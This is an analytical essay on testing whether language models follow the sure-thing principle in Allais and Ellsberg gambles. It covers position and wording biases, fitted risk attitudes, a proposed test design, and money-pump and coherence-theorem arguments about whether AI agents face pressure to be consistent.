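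A single human-looking answer can mislead, as the St. Petersburg game shows. In *Probing Outcome-Level Resemblance and Mechanism-Level Alignment in LLM Risk Decisions*, 26 of 28 models made finite bids for the original game at a temperature of 0.7, with a median of $10, which looks like human caution. In a version that stopped after 20 tosses, which cut the average prize from infinity to $21, 26 of the 28 models bid that average at the same temperature.

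The shortened game is worse, because it pays the same if heads comes up within 20 tosses and less if it doesn't. At least half of the 26 finite bids for the original game were $10 or less, so at least 11 models bid more for the shortened game than for the original. If those bids reflect preferences, they violate the sure-thing principle in its simplest form. More likely, the models calculated the average payout when it was finite, and otherwise gave the kind of small number that people give.

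### Wording, labels and order

In *Labels, Sources and Routes* (2026), models picked one of four meaningless labels, which appeared in a different order each time. Grok 3 picked the first option in all 50 requests. A Command model from Cohere picked the label "RV" in 47 of 48 usable answers, wherever it appeared in the list. If Grok 3 also picked the first option when choosing between gambles, its answers would show the Allais pattern when the experimenter listed A and D first, and consistent caution when A and C came first.

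Experimenters usually deal with position bias by showing each pair in both orders and averaging the results. But *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias* (2026) warns that averaging can conceal the problem. A model that always picks the first option chooses every gamble half the time, which looks like indifference. It also passes a test of P2, because it takes A exactly as often as C. Experimenters therefore need to report results for each order separately.

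A model that shows no order effect on one question may still show one on another. *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model* (2026) tested 30 models on choices between sooner and later rewards, and found that the effect of order depended on how far away the later reward was. For the Claude models, the effect was largest when the later reward was 20 to 50 years away.

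Paraphrasing a question can also change a model's answers. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) used models' choices to estimate how much they would pay for particular features, and the estimates varied widely between paraphrases. *Measuring Behavior Portability in Large Language Models* (2026) proposes a useful way to measure the effect of rewording in seven tasks, one of which is a choice between lotteries. It fits a rule to a model's choices under some wordings, uses the rule to predict choices under a new wording, and compares the predictions with those of a rule fitted to the new wording.

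### Fitted risk attitudes

Some researchers avoid relying on a single pair of answers by fitting prospect theory to many choices to estimate a language model's attitude to risk. These estimates are fragile. *Rethinking Prospect Theory for LLMs* presented 35 pairs of lotteries to seven models, 256 times each. The theory described two of the models too poorly for their estimates to mean much.

The study then replaced percentages with words such as "likely". To match each word to a percentage, it offered a model the same prize at either a stated percentage chance or a "likely" one, and varied the percentage until the model chose the two options equally often. With the matched words, the fitted attitudes to risk mostly stayed the same, but loss aversion and the weighting of probabilities shifted. The wording therefore changed the model's choices even though the matching test had implied that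 the odds were about the same.

The choice of formula can matter as much as the data. Ge and colleagues fitted two versions of prospect theory to the same human choices, with similar accuracy. In one version the exponent was 0.87, meaning that people valued money almost in proportion to its amount. In the other it was 0.04, which implies an extreme dislike of risk. The two exponents would give different predictions for Allais choices.

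### Stated odds and observed outcomes

An experimenter can also describe a gamble by listing past results instead of giving the odds. Ge and colleagues tested both formats on 20 models and 360 people, using three pairs of gambles. They either stated the odds, such as a 70 percent chance of $100, or listed 20 or 100 payoffs drawn from the same gamble.

When the odds were stated, the choices of three reasoning models, GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-R1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, correlated at 0.86 or higher with those of an agent that maximises the average payoff. The correlation was below 0.5 for the leading conversational models and 0.14 for people. But the conversational models weren't good substitutes for people either, since no leading model's choices had a correlation above 0.42 with human choices.

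When given lists of results, all the leading models moved away from maximising. GPT-5.1 and DeepSeek-R1 moved only a little, while the conversational models and the smaller open models trained to reason moved a lot. People, by contrast, came closer to maximising.

Part of this gap may be reasonable, because a list of results is only a sample. An outcome with a 1 percent chance is missing from 82 percent of lists of 20 results and from 37 percent of lists of 100. In an Allais test based on lists of 20, option B would usually appear to pay $1 million or $5 million every time. An agent that chose B from the list and A from the stated odds would have responded reasonably to different evidence. An experimenter who uses lists has to judge each choice against the list the agent saw, rather than against the hidden gamble.

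In most models, asking for a one-sentence explanation also moved choices closer to maximising, but asking for a longer mathematical explanation often left them further from it than the short one did.

### Choices, prices and stated probabilities

The experiment on sales leads, in which four models preferred the safer gamble but put a higher price on the riskier one, covered 28 pairs of gambles and eight checks in which one gamble was plainly better. Let c be the share of runs in which a model chooses the safer gamble, and v the chance that it gives the safer gamble the higher price. If the runs are independent, the choice and the prices disagree with probability

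c × (1 − v) + (1 − c) × v

A merely undecided model would score badly on this measure, since c = v = 0.5 gives 50 percent disagreement. The experiment's results therefore also include the difference between c and v, which is the smallest disagreement the two rates allow, however the runs are paired.

| Reasoning setting | Disagreement | Smallest possible |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 48% | 34% |
| Highest | 31% | 27% |

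More reasoning removed most of the noise but much less of the systematic conflict between choices and prices. The models rarely made mistakes when one gamble was plainly better, so they could compare gambles. The most likely explanation is the one psychologists give for people, that choosing draws attention to the chance of winning while pricing draws it to the size of the prize. A test of independence based on choices and one based on prices could therefore give opposite results for the same model.

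Zheng (2026), in *When AI Knows but Still Chooses Wrong*, found a gap between language models' choices and their beliefs. Eight GPT models, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, repeatedly chose between a bond that pays $3 and a stock that either pays or loses $10. A good stock has a 75 percent chance of paying and a bad one 25 percent, and the model has to infer from the results which kind it has. If q is the probability that the stock is good, the stock pays 10q − 5 dollars on average, so a player who cares only about the average should buy it when q is above 80 percent.

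Before each choice, the model described memories prompted by an unrelated picture. It chose the stock 16.8 percentage points more often after pleasant pictures than after unpleasant ones. Its stated probability that the stock was good hardly changed and stayed close to the correct figure. GPT-5.4 models were less affected. But when Zheng asked for the probability straight after the picture, the stated probabilities shifted too, so the beliefs may have looked steady partly because the models reported them later.

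Tests of the disjunction effect can have the same problem, because "you won" is pleasant news and "you lost" is unpleasant. A model could gamble more after one message than the other because of the messages' tone, without reasoning differently about the bet. A better test would use an event that is neither good nor bad news, such as whether a light is red or blue.

### Random sampling and separate conversations

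People's random errors complicate the Allais evidence, and models make them too. Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026), in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, allow for two kinds. With probability ε the model lapses and picks at random. Otherwise it tends towards the better option, with a precision β. For two options this gives

P(f) = ε/2 + (1 − ε) / (1 + e^(−β[u(f) − u(g)]))

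Ordinary errors become rare as the gap in utility between the options grows, but lapses don't. If the lapse rate ε is 10 percent, the model chooses even a terrible option in 5 percent of runs.

If β and ε are the same in both Allais problems, a model that maximises expected utility apart from these errors should choose A as often as it chooses C. Comparing these two rates is therefore safer than pairing separate runs and counting mismatches, because random answers alone can produce mismatches.

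The comparison also works if each run follows a consistent ranking but the ranking varies between runs. This is realistic, since *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) supports describing a model by several rankings instead of one.

Estimating a model's answer rates reliably takes many runs. With ten runs of each problem and rates near 50 percent, the difference between two problems' rates has a standard error of 22 percentage points. Reducing that to 5 points takes about 200 runs of each problem.

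Asking both questions in one conversation lets the model see its first answer, much as a person would remember it, and this can change its choices. In *The psychophysics of affect in large language models*, Kimi K2.5 took gambles with a higher average payoff than the sure sum in 94 percent of separate trials, but in 74 percent when it had a memory of earlier trials. For gambles with a lower average payoff than the sure sum, the rate rose from 10 to 26 percent. GPT-5 nano's choices hardly changed.

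A shared conversation can also make a model look consistent just because it repeats its earlier answers. Separate conversations are appropriate for testing an assistant that starts fresh with each client, and a shared one for testing an agent that makes many decisions within one long task.

### Imaginary prizes

Models don't receive any money in these tests. Zheng promised them a hypothetical $15 for taking part plus a share of their earnings, a scheme borrowed from experiments on people. The promise may improve the answers.

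In the St. Petersburg study, some prompts stated that the model had $100 or $10,000. Only five of the 28 models raised their bids moderately with wealth, as people do. Another 13 bid close to everything they had, and ten responded weakly or not at all. At a temperature of 0.7, only six models bid steadily more as their assigned jobs paid better. These results suggest that most of the bids didn't come from weighing what the money could buy, though ignoring wealth doesn't violate the sure-thing principle.

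A model may instead be reporting, for example, what it would advise a client to do or what a typical person would say. Advice can also be inconsistent, so testing it is still useful for a model that gives financial advice. But such a test is weaker evidence about what the model would do with resources it needs for its own task.

### Which agent is answering

Even if the answers express preferences, those preferences could belong to the trained model, to a character that the prompt asks it to play, or to the whole system of prompts and software around it. In the St. Petersburg study, adding "Imagine you are a human" at a temperature of zero raised the number of human-like response patterns from 13 to 27 out of 112, but 65 percent of the patterns stayed in the same category.

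Smaller changes also affect the answers. In *When Counterbalancing Hides the Bias*, translating 18 dilemmas into English flipped two to six answers for each of eight models. The answers also depended on whether the experimenter reached a model directly or through other software. Zheng trained one copy of GPT-4o mini on invented positive restaurant reviews and another on invented negative ones. The first then chose the stock in 51 percent of trials and the second in 42 percent.

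The practical approach is to test the whole configuration that will make the decisions, including its prompt, language, tools and temperature, and attribute the result to that configuration. If one configuration of a model gives A and another gives D, neither has violated P2 by itself, but the designer has a problem if both act for the same client.

### Measuring sensitivity to expected utility

Helzner's graded measure of how closely choices follow expected utility is the number α in a formula for choice. The method sets the utility of the worst prize at 0 and of the best at 1, and assumes that the probability of choosing option r is

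P(r) = exp(α × EU(r)) / Σ exp(α × EU(s))

where the sum covers all the options on offer. An α of zero means random choice, and a higher α means closer maximisation. The method estimates α together with the chooser's beliefs and utilities. It usually can't tell the last two apart, because a low opinion of a gamble's odds and a low opinion of its prizes have much the same effect on choices. In Helzner's designs, the data still pin down α fairly well.

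For the Ellsberg gambles, the urns held 60 to 120 balls and the prizes ranged from nothing to $3. Some prompts gave every count, some gave only limits such as "at least 20", and others gave the count for a single colour. The estimates of α were:

| GPT-4o temperature | α | Claude 3.5 Sonnet temperature | α |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | 110 | 0.0 | 85 |
| 0.3 | 107 | 0.2 | 56 |
| 0.7 | 100 | 0.5 | 82 |
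| 1.0 | 84 | 0.8 | 53 |
| 1.5 | 52 | 1.0 | 66 |

When the expected utilities of two gambles differ by 0.01, a chooser with an α of 110 takes the better one 75 percent of the time, and a chooser with an α of 52 takes it 63 percent of the time. When the difference is 0.1, both choosers take the better one more than 99 percent of the time.

The probability that α falls as the temperature rises is 98 percent for GPT-4o and 77 percent for Claude. Helzner's *Temperature and SEU Sensitivity* (2026), an earlier report on the GPT-4o data (SEU stands for subjective expected utility), concludes that the choice of model is the dominant factor. That seems premature, because Claude's temperature can't go above 1, and when the report drops GPT-4o's results at temperature 1.5, the probability for GPT-4o is also 77 percent.

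The estimates also reflect a two-step procedure, in which the model first writes an assessment of each gamble and then chooses among the assessments. A higher temperature could therefore lower α by making the assessments worse, the choices worse, or both.

Paired choices can reveal violations that α does not. Suppose an agent always chooses A over B and D over C, and let v be the utility of $1 million on the scale from 0 to 1. The formula gives the same odds, exp(α × (0.11v − 0.10)), for A over B and for C over D. Its closest fit to this agent therefore gives every option a probability of one half, which requires either α = 0 or v = 10/11 (about 0.909). The agent then appears to be choosing at random if α = 0, or to be indifferent if v = 10/11, even when its violation is deliberate and perfectly repeatable.

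Researchers can estimate α from ordinary decisions among any number of options, such as which insurance claim to investigate, while paired choices test only the situations an experimenter thought to include. α also distinguishes an agent that is nearly always right from one that is barely better than chance. But a low α doesn't prove carelessness, because an agent that carefully maximised something other than expected utility could also have a low α.

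### Designing a decisive test

A better test would offer the agent a reward it can use. Suppose an agent has to find as many errors as possible in a large set of documents, and each search helps. Before it starts, it chooses between two lotteries over the number of searches it can run. The software then draws one of 100 numbered lots and actually gives the agent the number of searches that its chosen lottery assigns to that lot.

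| Budget | Lots 1–4 | Lots 5–20 | Lots 21–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| f | 30 searches | 30 searches | z |
| g | none | 40 searches | z |

The experimenter changes only z, the common consequence, setting it to 0, 30 or 60. P2 requires the same preference between f and g each time. With z at 30, budget f guarantees exactly 30 searches, as in Allais's first problem. With z at 60, f still rules out zero searches, but the exact number is no longer certain, so this case separates a preference for certainty from a wish to avoid zero. The agent must do the same task whichever budget it chose, so that 30 searches lead to the same prospects under f and g.

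The experimenter should first check that more searches improve the agent's results and that the agent picks 40 over 30 when both are certain. They should then adjust the 40 in budget g until the agent takes f in about half its runs with z at zero. If the agent nearly always took the budget with the higher average, a small effect of z would not show. The comparison needs new runs, because some of the runs used for the adjustment will have come out near half by luck.

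The test uses three values of z, both orders of the options and three wordings, with 200 runs of each combination, for a total of 3,600 choices. In further runs, the agent states the guaranteed number of searches that it values as much as each budget. If the ranking of f and g changes with z in both the choices and the stated values, the form of the question is unlikely to explain the change.

To test how the agent responds to ambiguity, the software can draw from a box with an unknown mix of colours. The agent needs to be offered a bet on each colour, and the unknown box needs to offer a slightly larger budget, so that neither suspicion about one colour nor indifference can explain a refusal.

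A test of the everyday form needs two budgets whose payoffs depend on whether a light is red or blue. The agent chooses between them after seeing red, after seeing blue, and with the light hidden. The messages should be similar in length and tone, and the light must come on before the choice and be unrelated to it. Offering budgets that count only if the light is red, or only if it is blue, would show whether a conflict between the choices comes from the agent's preferences or from how seeing the color changes its estimates.

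The experimenter should also repeat the test with Allais's name and original prizes. If the human pattern appears only there, the model has probably learned the famous example but not the habit behind it. If the pattern also appears when the choices involve searches, in both orders and every wording, the agent is inconsistent in the kind of decision it will actually make.

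## Whether breaking the principle costs an agent anything

An agent that breaks the sure-thing principle in a well-designed test might still do its job well. Still, many writers on AI have expected capable agents to end up obeying the principle, because breaking it can make an agent lose resources and get nothing in return.

Omohundro (2008), in *The basic AI drives*, predicted that self-improving AI systems would represent their goals as utility functions and approximate rational economic behaviour. *AGI-08 Talk* (2009), the transcript of a talk on that paper, explains that irrational behaviour leaves a system open to exploitation, meaning that it can lose resources with no compensating benefit by its own values. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago and Chicago to Memphis will drive in circles, and competitors can charge for each leg. Markets and natural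 selection penalise only the flaws that somebody is already exploiting, but Omohundro expected a self-improving AI to look for every possible flaw in itself and remove those it could fix without using too many resources.

### Paying to switch, then paying to switch back

Yudkowsky (2017), in *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, applies this argument to a version of the Allais problem. Most people prefer a certain $1 million to a 90 percent chance of $5 million, but prefer a 45 percent chance of $5 million to a 50 percent chance of $1 million. An exploiter can combine the two choices into one decision tree:

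1. A switch points to "$1 million for certain". In a minute the exploiter will toss a coin. On heads the agent gets nothing, and on tails it gets whatever the switch points to. So far, it has a 50 percent chance of $1 million.
2. For a penny, the agent can turn the switch to "90 percent chance of $5 million". That would give it a 45 percent chance of $5 million overall, which it prefers, so it pays.
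3. The coin lands tails. The agent is now comparing a certain $1 million with a 90 percent chance of $5 million. It prefers the certain million and pays another penny to turn the switch back.

The agent is two pennies poorer than if it had left the switch alone. If the coin had landed heads, the agent would have been one penny poorer. Yudkowsky describes demonstrations like this as intuitive arguments, not proofs.

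In Allais's original problems, an agent that learns the winning ticket is between 1 and 11 faces a choice between a certain $1 million and a 10 in 11 chance of $5 million. The Allais pattern doesn't determine which it prefers. If it prefers the certain million, it will abandon its plan to choose D in the second problem. If it prefers the gamble, it will abandon its plan to choose A in the first. Either way, an exploiter can charge it twice in one of the two problems.

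An agent that follows Buchak's rule with r(p) = p² and utilities of 0, 1 and 2 for the three prizes values A, the certain million, at 1 and B at 0.9901 before the draw. If it learns that the ticket is between 1 and 11, A is still worth 1 but B is worth (10/11)² × 2, or about 1.65. If it starts with B, it will pay a small fee to switch to A, then pay again to switch back in the 11 percent of cases where the ticket is in that range.

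The same agent will pay to avoid free information. Suppose it can choose between A and B now, or first hear whether the ticket is between 1 and 11. It would choose A now, but if it waits, it will take the gamble whenever the choice matters, which amounts to choosing B. Assuming its utility is proportional to money up to $1 million, it would pay up to $9,900 to choose before the news arrives, whereas an agent that maximises expected utility would pay nothing.

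### Agents that look ahead

The trick with the switch works only on an agent that doesn't foresee its own choices. If the agent knows that it will turn the switch back on tails, it has no reason to pay for the first turn. It keeps its pennies but is left with a 50 percent chance of $1 million, which it likes less than a 45 percent chance of $5 million.

Foresight doesn't protect the agent from every such scheme. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) designs schemes in which the agent knows every offer in advance and still pays for something it could have kept for free. In one, the switch would start at the $5 million gamble. The agent foresees that if the coin lands tails, it will turn the switch to the certain million, so it pays beforehand to have the switch locked.

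Another scheme works directly on the original Allais pattern. A coin toss gives the agent option C on heads and option B on tails. After the toss, the agent may exchange C for D, or B for A, for a fee of, say, $20. It prefers D to C and A to B, so it will pay whichever way the coin lands. But the exchanges leave its overall chances exactly as they were:

| Plan | $5 million | $1 million | Nothing |
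|---|---|---|---|
| Keep C on heads, B on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |
| Exchange for D on heads, A on tails | 5% | 50% | 45% |

Before the toss, the agent can see that it will spend $20 for nothing. If the exploiter offers to cancel the exchanges for $10, it accepts, because losing $10 is better than losing $20. It could have avoided any loss by refusing all the offers, but it knows that it wouldn't refuse the exchanges.

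The scheme also works on the Ellsberg pattern. The agent gets the bet on red or yellow if the coin lands heads, and the bet on black if it lands tails. Each colour wins on exactly one side of the coin, so the agent has a 50 percent chance of $100 whatever the urn contains. After heads, the agent will pay to exchange "red or yellow" for "black or yellow", and after tails it will pay to exchange "black" for "red". With these exchanges, each colour still wins on exactly one side of the coin, so the agent pays and its overall chance of $100 is still 50 percent.

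Both schemes assume that the agent judges each choice only by what can still happen and can't commit itself to refusing the later offers. The two-penny trick also assumes that the agent doesn't look ahead.

### Past risks and commitments

The economist Peter Hammond proved in *Consequentialist Foundations for Expected Utility* (1988) that an agent must satisfy independence if it is dynamically consistent, meaning that it carries out the plans it preferred at the start, and always judges its options only by what can still happen. An agent with the Allais pattern therefore has to give up one of these two properties.

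Mark Machina argued in 1989 that an agent that breaks the principle should not ignore the risks it has already run. In his example, a mother has one treat and two children, and she would rather toss a coin for it than give it to either child outright. Her daughter wins the toss. Her son points out that she still prefers a toss to giving his sister the treat, and asks for another toss. She refuses because he has had his chance. An agent that learns its ticket is between 1 and 11 can similarly treat the other 89 tickets as risks it has already run. It then ranks its options as it did before the draw, keeps to its original choice and pays no fees.

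The mother's refusal is easy to accept because fairness depends on how a child came to get the treat. It is less obvious why an agent that cares only about money should let a prize it can no longer win affect its choice.

Edward McClennen's theory of resolute choice, set out in *Rationality and Dynamic Choice* (1990), also keeps the agent to its plan. The agent chooses the best plan for the whole decision tree and carries it out, even at points where it would choose differently if it were starting afresh. Gustafsson considers six versions of this idea and rejects them all as replies to his argument:

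- An agent that acts against its current preferences is irrational, because those preferences already cover everything it cares about.
- An agent that changes its preferences to suit the plan has conceded that there was something wrong with the old ones.
- If adopting a plan makes it impossible to deviate, the agent has gained an option that the original problem didn't include, and the problem could attach a cost to that option.
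- The agent may value sticking to plans for its own sake, either as an ordinary preference or as a preference about its preferences. But a past decision is no reason to act once the reasons for it have gone.
- The mildest version keeps to the plan unless the agent strictly prefers to deviate. It doesn't help here, because an agent with the Allais pattern does strictly prefer to deviate.

These are objections to resolute choice as a theory of rationality, and they matter less to someone building an agent. A designer can set the agent's policy before any exploiter appears, and the program can then follow it without needing a new reason at each step. Gustafsson would say that this agent no longer faces the original problem, but the designer only needs to prevent anyone from collecting the fees.

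Commitment has drawbacks, though. An agent using Buchak's rule that commits to A avoids the fees and gets a plan worth 1 instead of 0.9901. But 11 percent of the time it has to take the certain million even though it values the gamble at 1.65 at that point. A more serious practical problem is that a plan covers only the events someone thought of, and a committed agent has to follow it even if it turns out to be bad. If another agent takes over halfway through, it also needs a record of the plan or of the risks already run, because it can't infer the plan from the remaining options alone.

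### Changing plans under ambiguity

An agent that follows the worst-case rule can also abandon its plans. In Ellsberg's second problem it plans to bet on black or yellow. Suppose it then learns that the ball isn't yellow. If it updates every probability assignment in its set, the chance of red now lies between 1/3 and 1, and the chance of black between 0 and 2/3. Red has the better worst case, so the agent wants to change its bet.

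Larry Epstein and Martin Schneider, in *Recursive Multiple-Priors* (2003), proposed a restriction on the set of probabilities that prevents such reversals. They require the set to be "rectangular". In this example, that means combining every chance of yellow that the agent considers possible with every chance of red, given that the ball isn't yellow, that it considers possible. The original set links the two, since fewer yellow balls mean more black ones. Adding the missing combinations changes the agent's valuations at the start:

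| Bet | Original set | Rectangular set |
|---|---|---|
| Red | 1/3 | 1/9 |
| Black | 0 | 0 |
| Red or yellow | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Black or yellow | 2/3 | 0 |

The agent now prefers the bet on red or yellow from the start and sticks with it. But it no longer makes Ellsberg's choices, and it allows for a 1/9 chance of drawing red even though it knows that a third of the balls are red. The restriction also depends on what the agent will learn. If it were going to learn whether the ball was red, the original set would already be rectangular, and the agent could make Ellsberg's choices without going back on a plan.

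Robust planners for robots commonly use the same restriction because it lets them work backwards one step at a time. Garud Iyengar, and separately Arnab Nilim and Laurent El Ghaoui, developed the method in papers published in 2005. The value of a state is

V(s) = max over a of min over P in U(s, a) of { R(s, a) + γ Σ P(s′) V(s′) }

where U(s, a) is the set of transition probabilities that the planner considers possible after action a in state s. The planner assumes the worst separately at every state, which can make it far too cautious. Suppose a steady wind of unknown direction makes one leg of a drone's return trip take 8 minutes and the other 12. The trip takes 20 minutes whichever way the wind blows. But a rectangular set lets the wind turn against the drone on both legs, so the planner allows 24 minutes and won't send out a drone with a 22-minute battery.

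Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein argued in *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature* (2009) that problems like these count against treating ambiguity aversion as rational. In their view, agents with Ellsberg's preferences reverse their plans, avoid useful information or let irrelevant past bets affect their choices. They suggested that people who make Ellsberg's choices are misapplying a habit that works well in ordinary life, where the other side often knows more. Marciano Siniscalchi replied that an ambiguity-averse agent can foresee its changes of mind and plan around them, and that avoiding information can be a sensible part of such a plan. This answers the charge that the agent doesn't know what it is doing, but Gustafsson's scheme still works against the agent because it relies on this kind of foresight.

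### Why the worst-half objective changes its recommendation

An agent that maximises the average of its worst half of outcomes can reverse its plans even when it knows all the probabilities. In the earlier example, event E has a probability of one half, the first act pays 0 or 10 on E, the second pays 4, and both pay 100 otherwise. At the start, the outcomes on E make up the worst half, so the agent plans to choose the first act. Once E has happened, it applies the same rule to the remaining outcomes. The worst half of the first act's outcomes now pays 0, so the agent switches to the second act.

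The rule becomes stricter after E, because the worst half of the remaining outcomes is only the worst quarter of the original ones. One remedy is to have the agent remember that it is already in the worst half of the original outcomes, so that it now takes a plain average and keeps to the first act. Alternatively, the designer can apply the worst-half rule at every step from the beginning. The agent then values the first act at 0 and the second at 4, and never changes its mind, but its objective is much more cautious than the original one.

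### The dispute over coherence theorems

Thornley (2023) argues in *There are no coherence theorems* that no theorem shows that agents lose resources unless they act like expected-utility maximisers, although writers on AI risk have often claimed that "coherence theorems" prove this. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem and Savage's theorem identify which preferences fit expected utility, but neither is about losses. Dutch book arguments show that some agents will accept bets that guarantee a loss, but they constrain only beliefs. The complete class theorem covers policies that do worse than some alternative in at least one case and better in none, but it assumes that the agent can rank all its options.

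Thornley thinks this last assumption is doubtful. An agent may have no preference between a Fabergé egg and a long-lost wedding album, and still have none when a dollar is added to the egg. It could then trade the egg and a dollar for the album, then the album for the egg alone, and end up a dollar poorer. It can prevent this by never choosing anything it likes less than an option it has already turned down. On some modest assumptions, this policy never requires the agent to act against a preference.

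A commenter objected that all theorems have assumptions, and proved as a counterexample that an agent can't have cyclic preferences if it can put a price on any move between situations and nobody can pump money out of it. Thornley accepted the proof but pointed out that ruling out cycles is much less than establishing expected utility. By the end they largely agreed on the mathematics, and disagreed mainly about whether earlier authors had made an error or just left out an assumption. Grace (2021), replying to criticism by Rohin Shah in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, makes the weaker claim that coherence arguments show a pressure on AI systems.

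The dispute has limited bearing on the sure-thing principle. Thornley suspects that money-pump arguments for the other axioms also fail if agents needn't be able to rank every pair of options. But Gustafsson's schemes against the Allais and Ellsberg patterns require only the strict preferences that make up each pattern, not a ranking of every pair. The objection therefore protects an agent like Levi's, which has no settled preference in either Allais problem, but an agent that strictly prefers A to B and D to C has to rely on Machina's reply or McClennen's.

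### Whether AI agents face this pressure

Even if a scheme for exploiting an agent works in theory, the agent loses nothing unless someone uses it. The exploiter must know the agent's preferences and be able to offer suitable prizes. Lying to the agent or knowing more about the market than it does is often easier, and these methods work just as well on a perfect expected-utility maximiser. Company boards that decide by majority vote can have cyclic preferences, yet many firms with such boards do well in competitive markets.

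Removing inconsistencies also takes effort and computing power that developers could use to make the agent more skilful. Yudkowsky accepts that perfect coherence is usually impossible to compute, but that a powerful AI might still look coherent to people because they couldn't spot its mistakes. A self-improving agent also wouldn't necessarily prefer a more consistent successor. If the agent strictly prefers A to B and D to C, a successor that satisfied independence would lack at least one of those preferences, so it would sometimes choose wrongly by the current agent's ranking.

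Language models are in some ways easier to exploit than people. Anyone with access to a model can ask it the same questions thousands of times, look for choices that conflict, and exploit those conflicts in every copy. Once someone notices the problem, the developer can correct every copy too.

Recent work on exploiting or removing such inconsistencies has mostly dealt with probabilities, as with the bets that guaranteed small profits against a model's forecasts. Nobody seems to have published a test that runs a deployed agent through an Allais decision tree and charges it for switching its choice.

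An agent can also lose resources when no one is exploiting it. Suppose a software agent chooses a risky way of moving a database because the whole plan looks best, but halfway through comes to prefer the safe method. The work it has done is wasted. This could easily happen when an agent hands a long task from one session to the next, since the new session may see the remaining options without the reasoning behind the plan. Passing on the plan in the agent's notes would help, as would an objective that ranks the options the same way before and after the news, as expected utility does.

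Breaking the everyday form of the principle can cost an agent money in a single choice. An agent that would accept Tversky and Shafir's second gamble after either a win or a loss, but refuses it while the result of the first is unknown, gives up an average of $50 each time it refuses.
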